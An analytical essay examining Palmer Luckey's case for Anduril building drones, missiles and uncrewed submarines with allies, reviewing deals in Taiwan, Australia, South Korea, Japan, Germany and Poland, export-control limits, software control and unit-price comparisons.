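# Palmer Luckey's case for building autonomous weapons in allied countries

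## What Luckey argues, and what co-production means

Palmer Luckey is the American founder of Anduril Industries, a weapons company in Costa Mesa, California, that makes drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines and the software that links them. His mother homeschooled him in Long Beach, and he dropped out of college there to develop a virtual-reality headset. Facebook bought his firm, Oculus, for $2 billion in 2014, when he was 21, and he co-founded Anduril in 2017. Anduril had about 7,000 employees when the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded an interview with Luckey on 7 May 2026. The interviewer, Peter Robinson, put the company's projected revenue for the year at $4.3 billion and its value at around $60 billion. Luckey is Anduril's best-known figure, but Brian Schimpf is its chief executive and Christian Brose its president.

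Luckey argues that the United States should arm its allies rather than fight for them, and he has urged Taiwan to build weapons and sell them abroad. Anduril has signed agreements to develop or make its weapons in several allied countries, including one with the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Arming an ally can mean selling it weapons or building them in its factories, and neither arrangement by itself determines who may alter the weapons afterwards.

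### From a finished weapon to a shared design

Arms deals between allies range from buying a finished weapon to designing a new one together. The buyer does more of the work in deals closer to joint design, but doesn't always get more control.

| Arrangement | Who owns the design | Who makes the parts | Who can change the software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished purchase | The foreign designer | The designer and its suppliers | The designer | Taiwan's Altius drones |
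| Local assembly | The designer | The designer ships kits or large sections, and local workers join them | The designer | F-35 fighters in Japan |
| Licensed production | The designer, which charges a local firm for the right to use it | The local firm makes many or most of them | The designer, unless the licence includes the source code | F-15J fighters in Japan |
| Co-production | Usually the designer | Factories in both countries, under an agreed split | Usually the designer; the agreement may give the partner limited rights | F-16 fighters in four European countries |
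| Co-development | The partners jointly, or each for what it contributed | Both partners | Each partner for its own part, and the rest by agreement | The US-Japanese SM-3 Block IIA interceptor |

A single contract can include both a licence, which is a commercial right, and co-production, which is a division of labour that usually has the consent of both governments. A country moves up the ladder through technology transfer, the handover of the drawings, software, know-how or rights that a partner needs to build or change a weapon. A new factory alone does not move a country up the ladder.

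The software column would be empty for a rifle, but it may be the most important one for Anduril's products, because software steers the machine, recognises objects and copes with jamming. An ally that can build the airframe but cannot change the code has to wait for the designer to update it whenever an enemy changes tactics. Some of these products are close to being autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Many others navigate by themselves, but a person decides whether to strike.

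American law applies at every level of co-production. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require US government approval for exports of American weapons and weapons technology. They cover drawings, software and technical help as well as hardware, so Anduril needs permission to teach a foreign manufacturer to make one of its drones. A country also needs US consent to pass a US-origin weapon or its technology to a third country (known as retransfer), even if its own workers built the weapon.

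The rules affect how many weapons allies can make as well as who controls them. Jonathan Walberg, writing for the Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University, blames slow US deliveries to Taiwan less on politics than on production limits and regulation. Rocket motors, seekers and radomes are scarce, the same American production lines serve several allies, and ITAR restricts how much those allies can help. His explanation applies to weapons already sold. The delay to a further package, which President Trump has so far refused to approve, is purely political.

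### The gun store

Luckey's slogan dates back to at least May 2025, when he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the United States should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store" (Benzinga, *America Must Shift Roles From 'World Police' To 'World Gun Store'*). By 8 October 2025 he was applying the phrase to Anduril, telling an audience in Washington that he saw the company as "kind of the gun store of our allies and partners" (The Washington Times, 2025).

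He explained his reasoning most fully in the Hoover interview. He predicts that American voters will not support another large ground war on someone else's behalf, even for a good cause, because people of his generation have watched such wars become "long, multi-trillion dollar slogs". His main evidence is Afghanistan. He rules out sending American soldiers to other people's wars, but he does not argue for staying out of those wars altogether. At the October 2025 event he worried about isolationism among Republicans and recalled his mother's lesson that you cannot watch people you care about get beaten up and do nothing.

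Luckey argues that Washington should equip countries that want to defend themselves, but that Americans should not die for a government whose own people won't die for it. His example is again Afghanistan, where he said people turned out not to care much about keeping what the Americans had been defending. But Afghanistan also complicates his argument. Washington had equipped the Afghan army for nearly two decades, and tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police had died fighting the Taliban. When the state collapsed in 2021, the Taliban took over much of the equipment. Willingness to fight may well be the right condition for a sale, but it is hard for a supplier to measure beforehand, and the weapons remain after that willingness is gone.

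In the same interview, Luckey said that a shop has to deliver on time and keep goods in stock, and that it cannot pretend to be the only one in town when buyers can go to China or Russia. Defence Connect's *Top takeaways* reports that he also told the podcaster Shawn Ryan he wanted America to "actually keep those shelves stocked". Some buyers could turn to China, but Taiwan cannot, and it is hard to picture Poland ordering missiles from Russia. For governments like these, the alternative to a late American delivery is a European, South Korean or Israeli supplier, or a factory at home.

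So far, the argument supports selling and stockpiling weapons, but it does not require producing them abroad. A gun store sells finished guns, and customers who could make their own would need the store less. In his speeches, Luckey instead bases the case for making weapons in allied countries on his views on mass production.

### Missiles from car factories

Luckey (2026) wrote in *Defense revolution is underway*, a newspaper article of 5 June 2026, that "mass production volume and technological agility" together decide battles. He explained what this means for design most clearly in a lecture at the US military academy at West Point, which Defence Connect's *Stop building the Batmobile* reported no later than June 2026. Luckey said that American engineers in the Second World War designed tanks that car factories could already make, whereas the familiar story is that America turned its car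 factories into tank factories. In his account, the engineers chose the thickness of the steel, its heat treatment and the radius of each bend to suit the factories' presses, and they accepted heavier aircraft and ugly welds in order to produce more.

He would like to apply the same test today, so that every weapon that matters for deterring China would have to come off a line at Ford, General Motors, John Deere or Caterpillar after a week's training, at "a thousand a day rather than a thousand a decade". In October 2025 he had similarly said he wanted Anduril's products to suit the robot arms and milling machines that now make Ford pickup trucks and washing machines. About a year later, in an interview with the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, he called for missiles from car factories and aircraft from tractor factories (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions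 missiles made in car factories, underground battles*).

The idea is partly sound, because a weapon that needs rare skills and special tools will stay scarce however much Congress spends. But the bottlenecks Walberg lists are rocket motors, seekers and radomes, which a car-body plant does not make. Simple design speeds up production of the shell, but it shortens the wait for the harder components only to the extent that the designer can replace them with commercial ones. Tanks built in 1943 had no seekers, so the wartime example offers little evidence on this point.

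Volume is also an odd basis for an American's argument if the opponent is China. In a 2025 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Luckey said China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States and the world's largest missile arsenal. In May 2026 he added that development work costing a million dollars in America costs $50,000 to $100,000 in China. If numbers decide wars, the United States has reason to expect to lose unless it can add other countries' factories to its own. This is the best argument for allied production that Luckey's premises support, and Brose comes closer to making it than Luckey does. In a statement Anduril gave to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Brose said that the United States and its allies and partners together have the technology, people and manufacturing skill to mass-produce autonomous systems.

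Luckey prefers American factories to allied ones. At West Point he said he wanted important weapons made by industry in America "or as a consolation prize, our close allies", and that a weapon only Japanese car workers could build would make him sad, though less sad than one nobody could build. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in June that Alexander Chang, Anduril's managing director for East Asia, said the company's work in Taiwan does not conflict with Trump's "made in the USA" policy and would help to create a supply chain free of China. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, is less sure that the White House will agree, because Trump may not want new dependencies on Taiwan. As a compromise, it suggests that Taiwanese firms build plants in America to supply the US military and keep their plants at home for Taiwan's own needs and for export.

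Two of Luckey's other opinions count against sharing production. In the Hoover interview he complained that American companies had handed manufacturing to China and lost their engineering skill with it, so that the Chinese are now "the real engineers". If skill moves with manufacturing, a missile line in Taiwan or Japan would move some of it there, which is a gain for the ally and a loss for the United States. He also called patents "Chinese instruction manuals", said he hardly files any, and proposed that only US citizens should be able to read those on sensitive technology such as artificial intelligence. Co-production means giving a foreign factory the drawings, so someone this worried about leaks needs a reason to accept the risk. The argument that the United States cannot make enough weapons at home is a better reason than anything in the gun-store analogy.

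Autonomy is meant to solve a different shortage, that of people. On *60 Minutes* in May 2025, Luckey spoke of "one guy command and controlling 100 aircraft". A year later he imagined an aircraft carrier with a crew of 120 instead of 5,000, and a destroyer with 50 instead of a thousand (American destroyers carry a little over 300). Ships with few or no sailors could be stored in a sealed wrapper full of argon until a war came, an idea he calls the "Twinkie ship". Anduril has shown something more modest in Taiwan. In a recent exercise, one operator deployed two systems of the Altius-600M, a small tube-launched drone, against several targets at sea, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *安杜里爾創辦人倡議台灣建「自由堡壘」 公司擴大對台工業合作*. Going from two systems to a hundred aircraft is a large step that depends mostly on software.

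This promise is attractive to a country with few soldiers, such as Taiwan. But an imported drone saves as many operators as a home-made one, so the promise doesn't settle where the machines should be built. The Twinkie ship is even a case for building a stock and closing the production line, which is close to the opposite of what Luckey told students at National Taiwan University in the summer of 2025. In that speech, which The Free Press published, he said that old munitions gathering cobwebs in a depot no longer deter an enemy. Perhaps the hulls can sit in storage while their software changes. The stockpile would then stay useful only if someone could rewrite the software, and an ally that owned the hulls but couldn't do this itself would depend on others to do it.

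### The appeal to Taiwan

Only one part of Luckey's argument requires factories in an allied country, and he has made it mainly to Taiwan. It grew out of about a year of visits and interviews there and in America. Liao and Wang noted in *Taiwan should leverage high tech in national defense, says Anduril founder* that he was reportedly looking for more work with Taiwanese suppliers during his 2025 trip. Chen reported in *Anduril founder Palmer Luckey urges Taiwan to leverage tech edge as defense* that Luckey said in October 2025 that Taiwan's chip and manufacturing industries gave it a decisive advantage, and that the aim was to make China "never want to start" a fight. By January 2026, when Fox Business reported on him in *Defense tech company head calls for turning Taiwan into a 'prickly porcupine'* (2026), China had personally sanctioned him for arming the island, and he said he was proud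 of it.

In an interview on 4 June 2026, Luckey said Taiwan should look beyond semiconductors and become a major supplier of weapons, both for its own defence and for other countries', according to Focus Taiwan's *Anduril founder says Taiwan should become arms exporter; warns against China* (2026). A Chinese-language report from the same news agency, CNA's *拉奇：樂見台灣能成國防產品出口國 加深各國對台依賴* (2026), gives more of his reasoning. He argued that Taiwan is one of very few countries with the industry and technology to make advanced weapons entirely by itself, and that exports would help its economy and make other countries depend on it more. In a war, he said, the factories could switch from foreign orders to Taiwan's own.

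On 19 September 2026, Luckey returned to the subject at a defence forum hosted by the presidential office in Taipei. Focus Taiwan's *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports* (2026) reported that he asked Taiwan to produce more for export and ease its regulations, because foreign demand could help sustain the local industry that long-term deterrence needs. According to 何, he also used the speech to call for a "fortress of freedom" with industrial resilience as one of its walls.

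A small country's armed forces order in bursts, and a factory that finishes its order must find another customer or let its workers go. Israel and Sweden have long used exports to sustain arms industries bigger than their own forces could support. Taiwan has more reason than either to want a production line already running when a war begins, because a blockade could stop deliveries from overseas.

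Yet Luckey is in effect recommending the top of the ladder or a step beyond it, which is more than co-production normally gives. A drone that Taiwan builds to an Anduril design remains a US-origin weapon, so Taiwan could not sell it to, say, the Philippines without American consent. To export independently, Taiwan would need its own designs or a real share in jointly developed ones, and even then American components could make them subject to ITAR. Schimpf, as chief executive, has called for Washington to reset its export rules.

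In June 2026 Luckey could point to Taiwanese production of components. He wrote in an article of 5 June that Anduril had brought more than 15 Taiwanese companies into its supply chain in a year, making machined parts, electronics, batteries, motors and optics, and that its spending with local suppliers was on course to be 15 times its 2024 level. This business is useful and may teach those firms a good deal, but it makes them suppliers to an American manufacturer and doesn't give any of them the right to build, alter or export a complete weapon.

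The wartime switch would also hurt Taiwan's customers. If Taiwanese factories stop filling foreign orders when a war begins, every country that took Luckey's advice to depend on Taiwan loses its supplier. Taiwan cannot guarantee those countries on-time delivery and also plan to keep all its weapons in an emergency. The same blockade that makes home production valuable would also cut the factories off from imported parts and fuel, so Taiwan might have a good deal less capacity for its own use than it had in peacetime.

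### A "reasonable critique" and an interested party

In the Hoover interview, Luckey raised the main objection to his own view unprompted. He said someone could think that "we should maintain a tight grip on all these weapons", and that selling to the Japanese and the Germans and letting them do their own thing is unwise given "how it went last time". He called this a "reasonable critique". He answered by returning to his first premise, that Americans will not fight another big ground war for somebody else, and said the country therefore has to take a different approach.

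That answer misses the objection. It may show that the United States will no longer send troops, but it does not show that weapons in other countries' hands will stay there or that those countries will use them well. Someone could accept everything Luckey says about voters and still want tight control over weapons. Luckey himself wants it for some of them. In the same conversation, he said that the United States does not want even its allies to have nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and that nuclear arsenals and research on biological weapons need government involvement. So he and his critic disagree about which weapons need tight control, and he exempts cheap autonomous missiles and drones without saying why.

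The objection is also stronger against factories than against sales. A government that buys a thousand missiles will run out in a long war and must come back to Washington for more, which gives Washington a say in how the war goes. If the government has a production line and the know-how to run it, it needs to come back less often, or perhaps only for certain parts.

Later in the interview, Robinson raised a warning by the late Henry Kissinger about fights between AI-flown aircraft. Luckey disagreed with it, then told the audience to take what he said "with a pound of salt" because he is the one "making billions of dollars". "Don't trust me," he said. He said people should ask the officers who have to use these weapons, and named the Air Force unit now flying Fury, Anduril's uncrewed jet. That is decent advice for finding out whether the aircraft works, but those officers are his customers,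 and whether Taiwan or Poland should build American-designed missiles is outside their job.

Luckey's interest in allied buyers goes beyond increasing sales, because every government that can buy Anduril's drones and missiles lowers the risk of building them before anyone has ordered. Anduril develops products with its own money, including $900 million for Fury and its factory, and looks for buyers afterwards. Luckey said in May 2026 that this would not work for an aircraft carrier because there would be no "secondary market" if the US Navy declined it. For drones and missiles, the allies are that market. He also said that Anduril earns a margin of about 40 percent on its most mature products while charging a tenth of what its competitors do, and that it puts all of that margin back into research.

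On 19 September 2026, the day he urged Taiwan to export, Luckey told reporters in Taipei that Trump's delay over a $14 billion arms package was "definitely affecting the business", and that he had discussed Taiwan arms sales with Trump, the vice-president and the secretary of state, according to Reuters' *Defence Firm Anduril Says US Delay on Taiwan Arms Sales* (2026). His advice to Taiwan is only partly in Anduril's interest, since Anduril would benefit from a larger Taiwanese parts industry but would face competition from a Taiwanese company with its own designs and foreign customers. He also has a growing influence on what Washington will want to buy. Terrill reported in October 2026 that Luckey is leading Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future weapons and battlefields, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich.

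## Taiwan, Australia, Japan and South Korea: what has been signed, built and delivered

Taiwan has received hundreds of Anduril's drones, all imported as finished weapons. Australia has gone furthest in building an Anduril weapon domestically, the uncrewed submarine Ghost Shark. South Korea has agreements but little hardware. Evidence of a firm production deal in Japan is lacking.

| Country | Local partner | Weapon | Rung on the ladder | Signed | Made or delivered | Latest evidence |
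|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Defence ministry, as buyer | Altius-600M | Finished purchase | 291 systems | All 291 delivered | November 2026 |
| Taiwan | Defence ministry, as buyer | Altius-700M and Altius-600 ISR | Finished purchase | 2,032 drones, August 2026 | No confirmed deliveries | November 2026 |
| Taiwan | NCSIST, the state weapons institute | Barracuda-500 | Co-production, planned | Agreement to cooperate, 2025 | One on display, no confirmed production | September 2025 |
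| Taiwan | NCSIST | Dive-LD underwater drone | Finished purchase; co-production planned | One vehicle; co-production agreement, 2025 | One due in August 2026 | June 2026 |
| Taiwan | MIRDC, a state-backed research centre | Drones and their parts | Component supply only | Memorandum, June 2026 | Parts from local firms | September 2026 |
| Australia | Navy and defence scientists | Ghost Shark | Co-development, then local production | A$1.7 billion contract, September 2025 | Prototypes and a first production vehicle | October 2025 |
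| South Korea | Korean Air | Uncrewed aircraft | Co-development and licensed production, planned | Contract, August 2025 | No confirmed product | August 2025 |
| South Korea | HD Hyundai | Uncrewed ship | Local construction of a prototype | Cooperation agreement, 2025 | First hull under construction | November 2025 |
| Japan | None confirmed | None confirmed | None | Nothing confirmed | Nothing confirmed | None |

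A signed agreement does not mean that a production line exists. A memorandum of understanding records what two sides hope to do but, unlike a contract, seldom obliges either to spend money. A prototype can show that a design works, but only serial production shows that a factory can build it repeatedly at a known price.

### Altius: delivered quickly, without chargers

The Altius-600M is a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it looks for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Taiwan's army wants it mainly for use against armoured vehicles and fortified positions. The US State Department approved the sale of 291 systems for $300 million in June 2024, according to GovConExec's *Anduril Delivers First Batch of Loitering Munitions to Taiwan*. Neither side announced the contract date, but Breaking Defense's *Anduril increases Indo-Pacific footprint with Taiwan, South Korea partnerships*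 reported that the first delivery, in August 2025, came six months after signing. O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Weekly Arms Update* that Taiwan had all 291 by 18 March 2026. They give the time from notification to delivery as 14 months, which fits the first batch, but the whole order took up to 21 months.

Even 21 months is fast for an American arms delivery to Taiwan. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) puts the value of American weapons notified to Congress but not yet delivered to the island at $30.16 billion. The backlog includes Harpoon anti-ship missiles on coastal launchers. Congress was notified of that sale in October 2020, and Taiwan expects the first batch of missiles by the end of 2026. Anduril was quicker partly because it built the drones at its own financial risk, as Calibre Defence's *Anduril expands and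 deepens Indo-Pacific footprint* noted. This is good evidence for Luckey's argument that weapons should be kept in stock, but no evidence for his argument that they should be built in allied countries, since Taiwan bought the drones finished.

Taiwan's army fired dozens of Altius drones in a live exercise in June 2026, and all hit their targets, 何 reported. In November it made coordinated two-drone attacks a main part of its half-yearly drone evaluation, according to 蕃新聞's *陸軍無人機比武秀「雙機協同攻擊」 Altius系列將再買2032架* (2026). Success on a home range is weak evidence of how the drones would perform under Chinese jamming. Several of Taiwan's Switchblade 300s, smaller loitering munitions from another American maker, crashed during training in August after signal and frequency-switching errors.

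The Altius purchase also did not include battery chargers. The manufacturer's chargers were made in China, so the Americans left them out of the offer, and the Taiwanese army did not notice, according to 自由時報's *數百架ALTIUS無人機來台有電池卻沒充電器形同癱瘓 國軍急亡羊補牢* (2026). American personnel had to recharge any drone whose battery ran down. The army had also ordered nearly eight spare batteries for every drone and later asked to cut the number, the broadcaster ETTV America reported in September. The army said every delivered drone was fully charged and ready for war, but a full charge is more useful on the first day of a war than over months of storage and training.

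Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from the ruling party, replied that a China-free supply of chargers now exists and that Taiwan will make the batteries. This would be a real gain in independence and easy to achieve, because Taiwanese electronics firms can make chargers without owning any part of the drone's design. Local production can therefore bring some of its benefits even when the design is foreign-owned.

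### Barracuda-500: a timetable before the terms

The Barracuda-500, Anduril's low-cost autonomous cruise missile, is the main test of whether Taiwan can move from buying the company's weapons to making them. The local partner is the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology (NCSIST), the state body that develops most of Taiwan's own weapons. NCSIST displayed the missile at a Taipei arms fair in September 2025. *In first, Taiwan, US firm to make missile, underwater drone* (2025), an AFP dispatch published by SpaceWar, reports that officials at the fair said NCSIST and Anduril had agreed earlier that year to make it jointly. NCSIST said it would need 18 months to build a supply chain, and that all the components would be Taiwanese. Its president, Li Shih-chiang, explained that even under blockade Taiwan should be able to "manufacture every weapon we need to protect ourselves".

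Grey Dynamics' *Barracuda-500* gives a target price of under $216,000 (NT$6.5 million) a missile and describes the 18 months as the time to mass production, which normally takes longer than building a supply chain. On either reading, 18 months from the fair runs to March 2027.

At the same fair, an NCSIST source was much more cautious, telling the defence publisher Janes that the institute was "in the first stage of discussions" about production and that the two sides still had to agree on several key points (Kadidal, 2025, *TADTE 2025*). NCSIST wanted a ground-launched version for the navy instead of the air-launched one on its stand, and the right to produce the ground-launched version was also unsettled. Anduril unveiled a ground-launched Barracuda-500 later that month, but Massa (2025), in *Anduril unveils its new ground-launched BARRACUDA-500 stand-off munition*, still described NCSIST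 as negotiating over both purchases and local production.

Both accounts can be true if the earlier agreement was to cooperate and left the rights and terms for later. In that case, the 18 months started before anyone had settled what NCSIST was allowed to build. Those rights matter more if all the parts are to be Taiwanese, because local firms would need drawings and test data for every component they replaced. Using only Taiwanese parts would prevent a blockade from cutting off the production line's supply of parts, but not its fuel or raw materials.

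Progress since then appears to have been slow. In his June 2026 article, Luckey listed the Altius fleet, the Dive-LD underwater drone and the Lattice software among Anduril's work in Taiwan, but left out the Barracuda. He was writing for Taiwanese readers and had good reason to mention a missile line there. No later evidence shows a settled production contract or a missile made in Taiwan, though the omission isn't proof and negotiations may have continued in private.

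On 13 May 2026 Anduril announced a framework agreement with the Pentagon for at least 3,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500Ms for the US Army, according to Chomsky (2026), in *U.S. Department of War and Anduril sign agreement for mass production*. Massa reported that in September 2025 the company was aiming for a capacity of 7,000 to 9,000 a year by the end of 2026. If Anduril comes close to that capacity, Taiwan could probably import the missile sooner than it could make it, and the case for a Taiwanese production line would rest almost entirely on the risk of a blockade.

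### Why the prices do not compare

Dividing $300 million by 291 gives a cost of about $1.03 million per Altius system, nearly five times NCSIST's target cost for a much larger cruise missile. This comparison alone doesn't establish that local production saves a lot of money, because the unit cost depends heavily on which total is used, as the later Altius sale shows.

| Figure | Total | Quantity | Average |
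|---|---|---|---|
| US approval, June 2024 | $300 million | 291 Altius-600M systems | $1.03 million |
| US notification, December 2025 | $1.1 billion | 2,032 Altius drones of two types | $541,000 |
| Taiwanese contract, August 2026 | $876 million | The same 2,032 | $431,000 |
| NCSIST target, September 2025 | Not applicable | One Barracuda-500 | Under $216,000 |

The second sale covers 1,554 Altius-700M loitering munitions and 478 Altius-600 surveillance drones. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, gave legislators these quantities in January 2026, O'Connor (2026) reported in *Weekly Arms Sales Tracker*. Taiwan signed the contract on 27 August. According to O'Connor and colleagues, it is worth about a fifth less than the sum in the notification, apparently because it pays only for the physical systems. First deliveries could come before the end of 2026, but the final deadline is now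 2033.

A notification to Congress gives an upper estimate for a whole package, which normally includes launchers, control stations, training, spares and technical support. Taiwan's budget suggests that the first sale cost well below that maximum. 蕃新聞 reports an allocation of a little over NT$5.7 billion, roughly $180 million, for the 291 Altius systems and 685 Switchblades together. Even if the Switchblades had been free, each Altius system would have cost little more than $600,000. If the Switchblades cost about $84,000 each, as the American approval implied, each Altius system would have cost a little over $400,000, close to the average in the second contract. This estimate is rough, and it would be too low if other budget lines covered some of the cost.

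NCSIST's $216,000 is a target cost per missile in mass production, and it may not include the factory, the launchers, the training or whatever Anduril charges for the design. A fair comparison would need the price of either a signed Barracuda package for Taiwan or a single Altius without extras. Until one of these is available, the figures can't show that Taiwanese production would be cheaper than importing.

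### Underwater drones, parts and another memorandum

SpaceWar reported that on 18 September 2025 NCSIST signed an agreement to co-produce an Anduril underwater drone. A day later, a project official told Kadidal that the institute would co-produce two types, the Dive-LD and the smaller Copperhead, and would sign the agreements for them at the end of the year. NCSIST planned to adapt the Dive-LD, which is 5.8 metres long and can stay under water for ten days, to detect mines and submarines.

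By June 2026 NCSIST had bought a Dive-LD, due to reach Taiwan in August, and its staff were training on one lent by Anduril (中央社, *中科院DIVE-LD無人載具接訓 強化水下感測維護國安*, 2026). In March the borrowed vehicle had helped search for a missing F-16V fighter, according to a companion 中央社 article. NCSIST hopes to apply what it learns to its own underwater vehicles. That is a sensible way to start and may teach the institute more than assembling kits would, but for now it has bought a finished product.

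On 3 June 2026 Luckey signed another memorandum in Taipei, with the government-sponsored Metal Industries Research and Development Centre (MIRDC). It covers autonomous systems, key drone components and "localized production", according to the Taipei Times article *Research group to work with US defense firm on drone development* (2026). The article mentions no quantity or price and names no weapon.

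Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration said it had helped more than ten Taiwanese firms win trial or mass-production orders from Anduril for airframe structures, payload equipment and power systems. This broadly supports Luckey's count of more than 15 new suppliers, though trial orders are usually much smaller than mass-production orders. Luckey also cites a 15-fold rise in local spending since 2024 but gives no dollar amount. Anduril opened its Taiwan office only in 2025, so the starting sum may have been tiny.

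### The package Trump held back

Taiwan's supply of American weapons also depends on political decisions in Washington. A further $14 billion package, first reported in February 2026, was waiting for President Trump's approval when he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Afterwards Trump said he was keeping it on hold and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to The Korea Herald's *US defense firm Anduril says Taiwan arms sale delay affects business* (2026).

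In September Luckey told reporters that Anduril's business with Taiwan "would be in a different place" if the package were moving, and that the delay was also holding up progress in other areas. He would not say which of the company's products the package contained, so outsiders cannot estimate the loss. He did not criticise Trump, who he said had to weigh warnings that China might hurt American consumers, for instance by restricting rare earths.

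Taiwan was able to sign for the 2,032 Altius drones during the hold because they belonged to the December 2025 package. O'Connor and colleagues found that deadlock in Taiwan's legislature over a special defence budget was also an obstacle, and had left several American offers close to expiry in March. But the legislature answers to Taiwanese voters, while an American president bargaining with China does not. After a second Trump–Xi summit in September, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute could not imagine the held package moving before early 2027, and the Taiwan Security Monitor's analysts agreed.

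To make the weapons itself, as Luckey urges, Taiwan would still need US approval. Kratos, another American drone maker, was still seeking US authorisation in October 2026 for Taiwan to produce the Mighty Hornet IV, a one-way attack drone that the two sides developed together, according to Wu and Chin (2026), in *US defense firm planning local drone production*. A president can withhold a production licence as well as a shipment. But once a line is running, the tools, drawings and trained workers are on the island, so a later refusal does less immediate harm than it would to a country waiting for deliveries. Local production would therefore have protected Taiwan from the 2026 hold only if Washington had approved it some years before.

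China has also put pressure on the seller. In July 2024 it sanctioned Anduril, banning visas for its top executives, freezing property and forbidding business with the company in China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Polygon Journal's *Taiwan receives U.S.-made Altius loitering munitions*. In December 2025, the month of the $11.1 billion package, it sanctioned Luckey for selling weapons to Taiwan. Altius deliveries continued regardless. Anduril sells to the Pentagon and Taiwan, so it had few Chinese customers to lose. The chargers suggest that China could put more pressure on the company by restricting the parts it gets from China.

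### Ghost Shark in Australia

Australia's defence department helped fund development from the start. In 2022 it agreed with Anduril to share the cost of a A$140 million programme for three prototypes of the Ghost Shark, an extra-large uncrewed submarine. The first appeared in April 2024, a year early according to the government. On 10 September 2025 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Ghost Sharks to carry out surveillance and strikes.

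Anduril opened a factory in Sydney at the end of October 2025 and showed the first production submarine there, with delivery to the navy planned for January 2026. More than 40 Australian companies supply the programme. The government has said only that it will buy "dozens" of the submarines, and the contract also pays for maintenance and further development. As with the Altius package, dividing the total by a guessed number of units would not give a reliable unit price.

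Ghost Shark is the strongest case in the region for building with an ally. Australia helped pay for the prototypes, could assess them before ordering, and then bought enough to justify a factory. Taiwan's NCSIST, by contrast, announced a date and a price for the Barracuda before it had secured the rights. Australia also doesn't face the kind of blockade Taiwan fears, so the partners had time to build and assess prototypes first.

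The factory nevertheless belongs to the Australian subsidiary of an American company. It gives Australia workers, suppliers and repair facilities it can use in a crisis, but it does not by itself give the navy the right to rewrite the submarine's software or sell the design. Ministers have talked of exporting Ghost Shark to allies, and a foreign order would show how much say Australia has over such sales.

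### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has a strong reason to want autonomous weapons because its armed forces have shrunk by a fifth since 2019, to about 450,000. It also has large arms and shipbuilding companies. In August 2025 Anduril announced an office in Seoul led by John Kim, a former president of Boeing Korea, and planned to double its staff there within a year. Anduril signed a contract with Korean Air, whose aerospace division already makes drones.

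Calibre Defence wrote that the partnership would lead to licensed production. Breaking Defense wrote that the companies would develop uncrewed aircraft together, but would only explore setting up a factory in Korea and manufacturing Anduril products under license for the region. Breaking Defense's account is safer to rely on because there is no evidence yet of a jointly designed aircraft or a licensed production line.

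More has come of Anduril's work with the shipbuilder HD Hyundai. In November 2025 Anduril said that the first hull of a new uncrewed surface ship, a prototype, was under construction in South Korea, and that it would assemble later ones in Seattle for the US Navy. This arrangement suits Luckey's preference for American factories and uses Korean shipbuilding skill, which the United States is short of. However, South Korea would get work on only one hull unless its own navy or another customer placed an order.

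Japan's export rules are clearer than Anduril's plans for the country. Tokyo long restricted exports of finished military equipment largely to five uses: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. In December 2023 it allowed Japanese firms to send complete weapons made under a foreign licence back to the country that owns the design. A Japanese plant making an Anduril missile under licence could therefore help to refill American stocks. The coalition that took office in October 2025 agreed to abolish the five categories during 2026, which would make it possible to sell such a missile to other countries. Such a sale would still need Tokyo's approval and Washington's consent to the retransfer.

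## Britain, Germany and Poland: local production and control of the software

Anduril announced a German partnership in June 2025 and a Polish one four months later, but the Polish one has gone much further. A state-owned plant in Bydgoszcz plans to assemble its first Barracuda-500M cruise missiles by December 2027, while the German partnership has no publicly known order, prototype or factory. Britain has bought Altius drones for Ukraine, and a British factory has been planned. There is no evidence that any of the three governments has gained the right to rewrite Anduril's software.

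### Rheinmetall: "built with, not for"

Rheinmetall (2025) announced on 18 June that it and Anduril would develop European variants of the Barracuda missile and the Fury jet, and would look into making solid rocket motors for Europe. The missile and the jet would both connect to Battlesuite, Rheinmetall's own software, which Cushman describes in *Anduril partners with Rheinmetall to bring capabilities to European market* as a "digital platform for networked military systems". The rocket motors are the vaguest part of the plan, although they would do most to relieve a known shortage.

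The partners summed up their approach as "built with, not for", and promised to put "European sovereignty, local control, transparency, and adaptability" ahead of dependency. The version of the release in EDR Magazine's *Anduril Industries and Rheinmetall Partner to Design and Manufacture Barracuda, Fury* (2025) omits "European sovereignty" and has the heading "Built with Europe" where Rheinmetall's has "Built in Europe". The difference is small, but only Rheinmetall's heading specifies a place of manufacture.

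Both versions state that the two companies will jointly develop and produce the systems, but trade reports at the time were less definite. Trimble (2025), in *Anduril, Rheinmetall Partner On European Versions Of Fury, Barracuda*, wrote that the companies would "potentially" co-produce them, and Shephard Media's *Anduril and Rheinmetall to bring capabilities to Europe* described European production as "on the table". The partners were aiming for co-development, but they gave no quantity, price, site or date.

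Their most concrete promise about control is that each country could configure its own command-and-control systems for Fury and set its own "operational constraints". A government might require a person to approve every weapon release, or keep the aircraft out of certain airspace. This control would be useful, but a customer can only adjust the settings that the software's developer has provided, and a new kind of jamming may require a change that no setting covers.

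A year later, Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, said only that the work was "still ongoing" (Financial Times, *Defence tech start-up Anduril calls for reset of US arms export controls*). Rheinmetall can move faster. Its venture with the boat maker Kraken began series production of an uncrewed vessel in Hamburg in April 2026, with an initial plan to build about 200 a year (Dee, 2026, *Kraken commences K3 USV production with Rheinmetall, partners with Anduril*).

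Rheinmetall also sought another cruise missile. On 13 April 2026 it announced a joint venture with Destinus, a Dutch-based company that makes the Ruta missile used by Ukraine. The venture would be based in Unterlüß, Lower Saxony, with Rheinmetall owning 51 percent and Destinus 49 percent, according to *Rheinmetall and Destinus to form joint venture for missiles* (Fiorenza, 2026). The partners hoped to set it up in the second half of the year, once regulators approved it.

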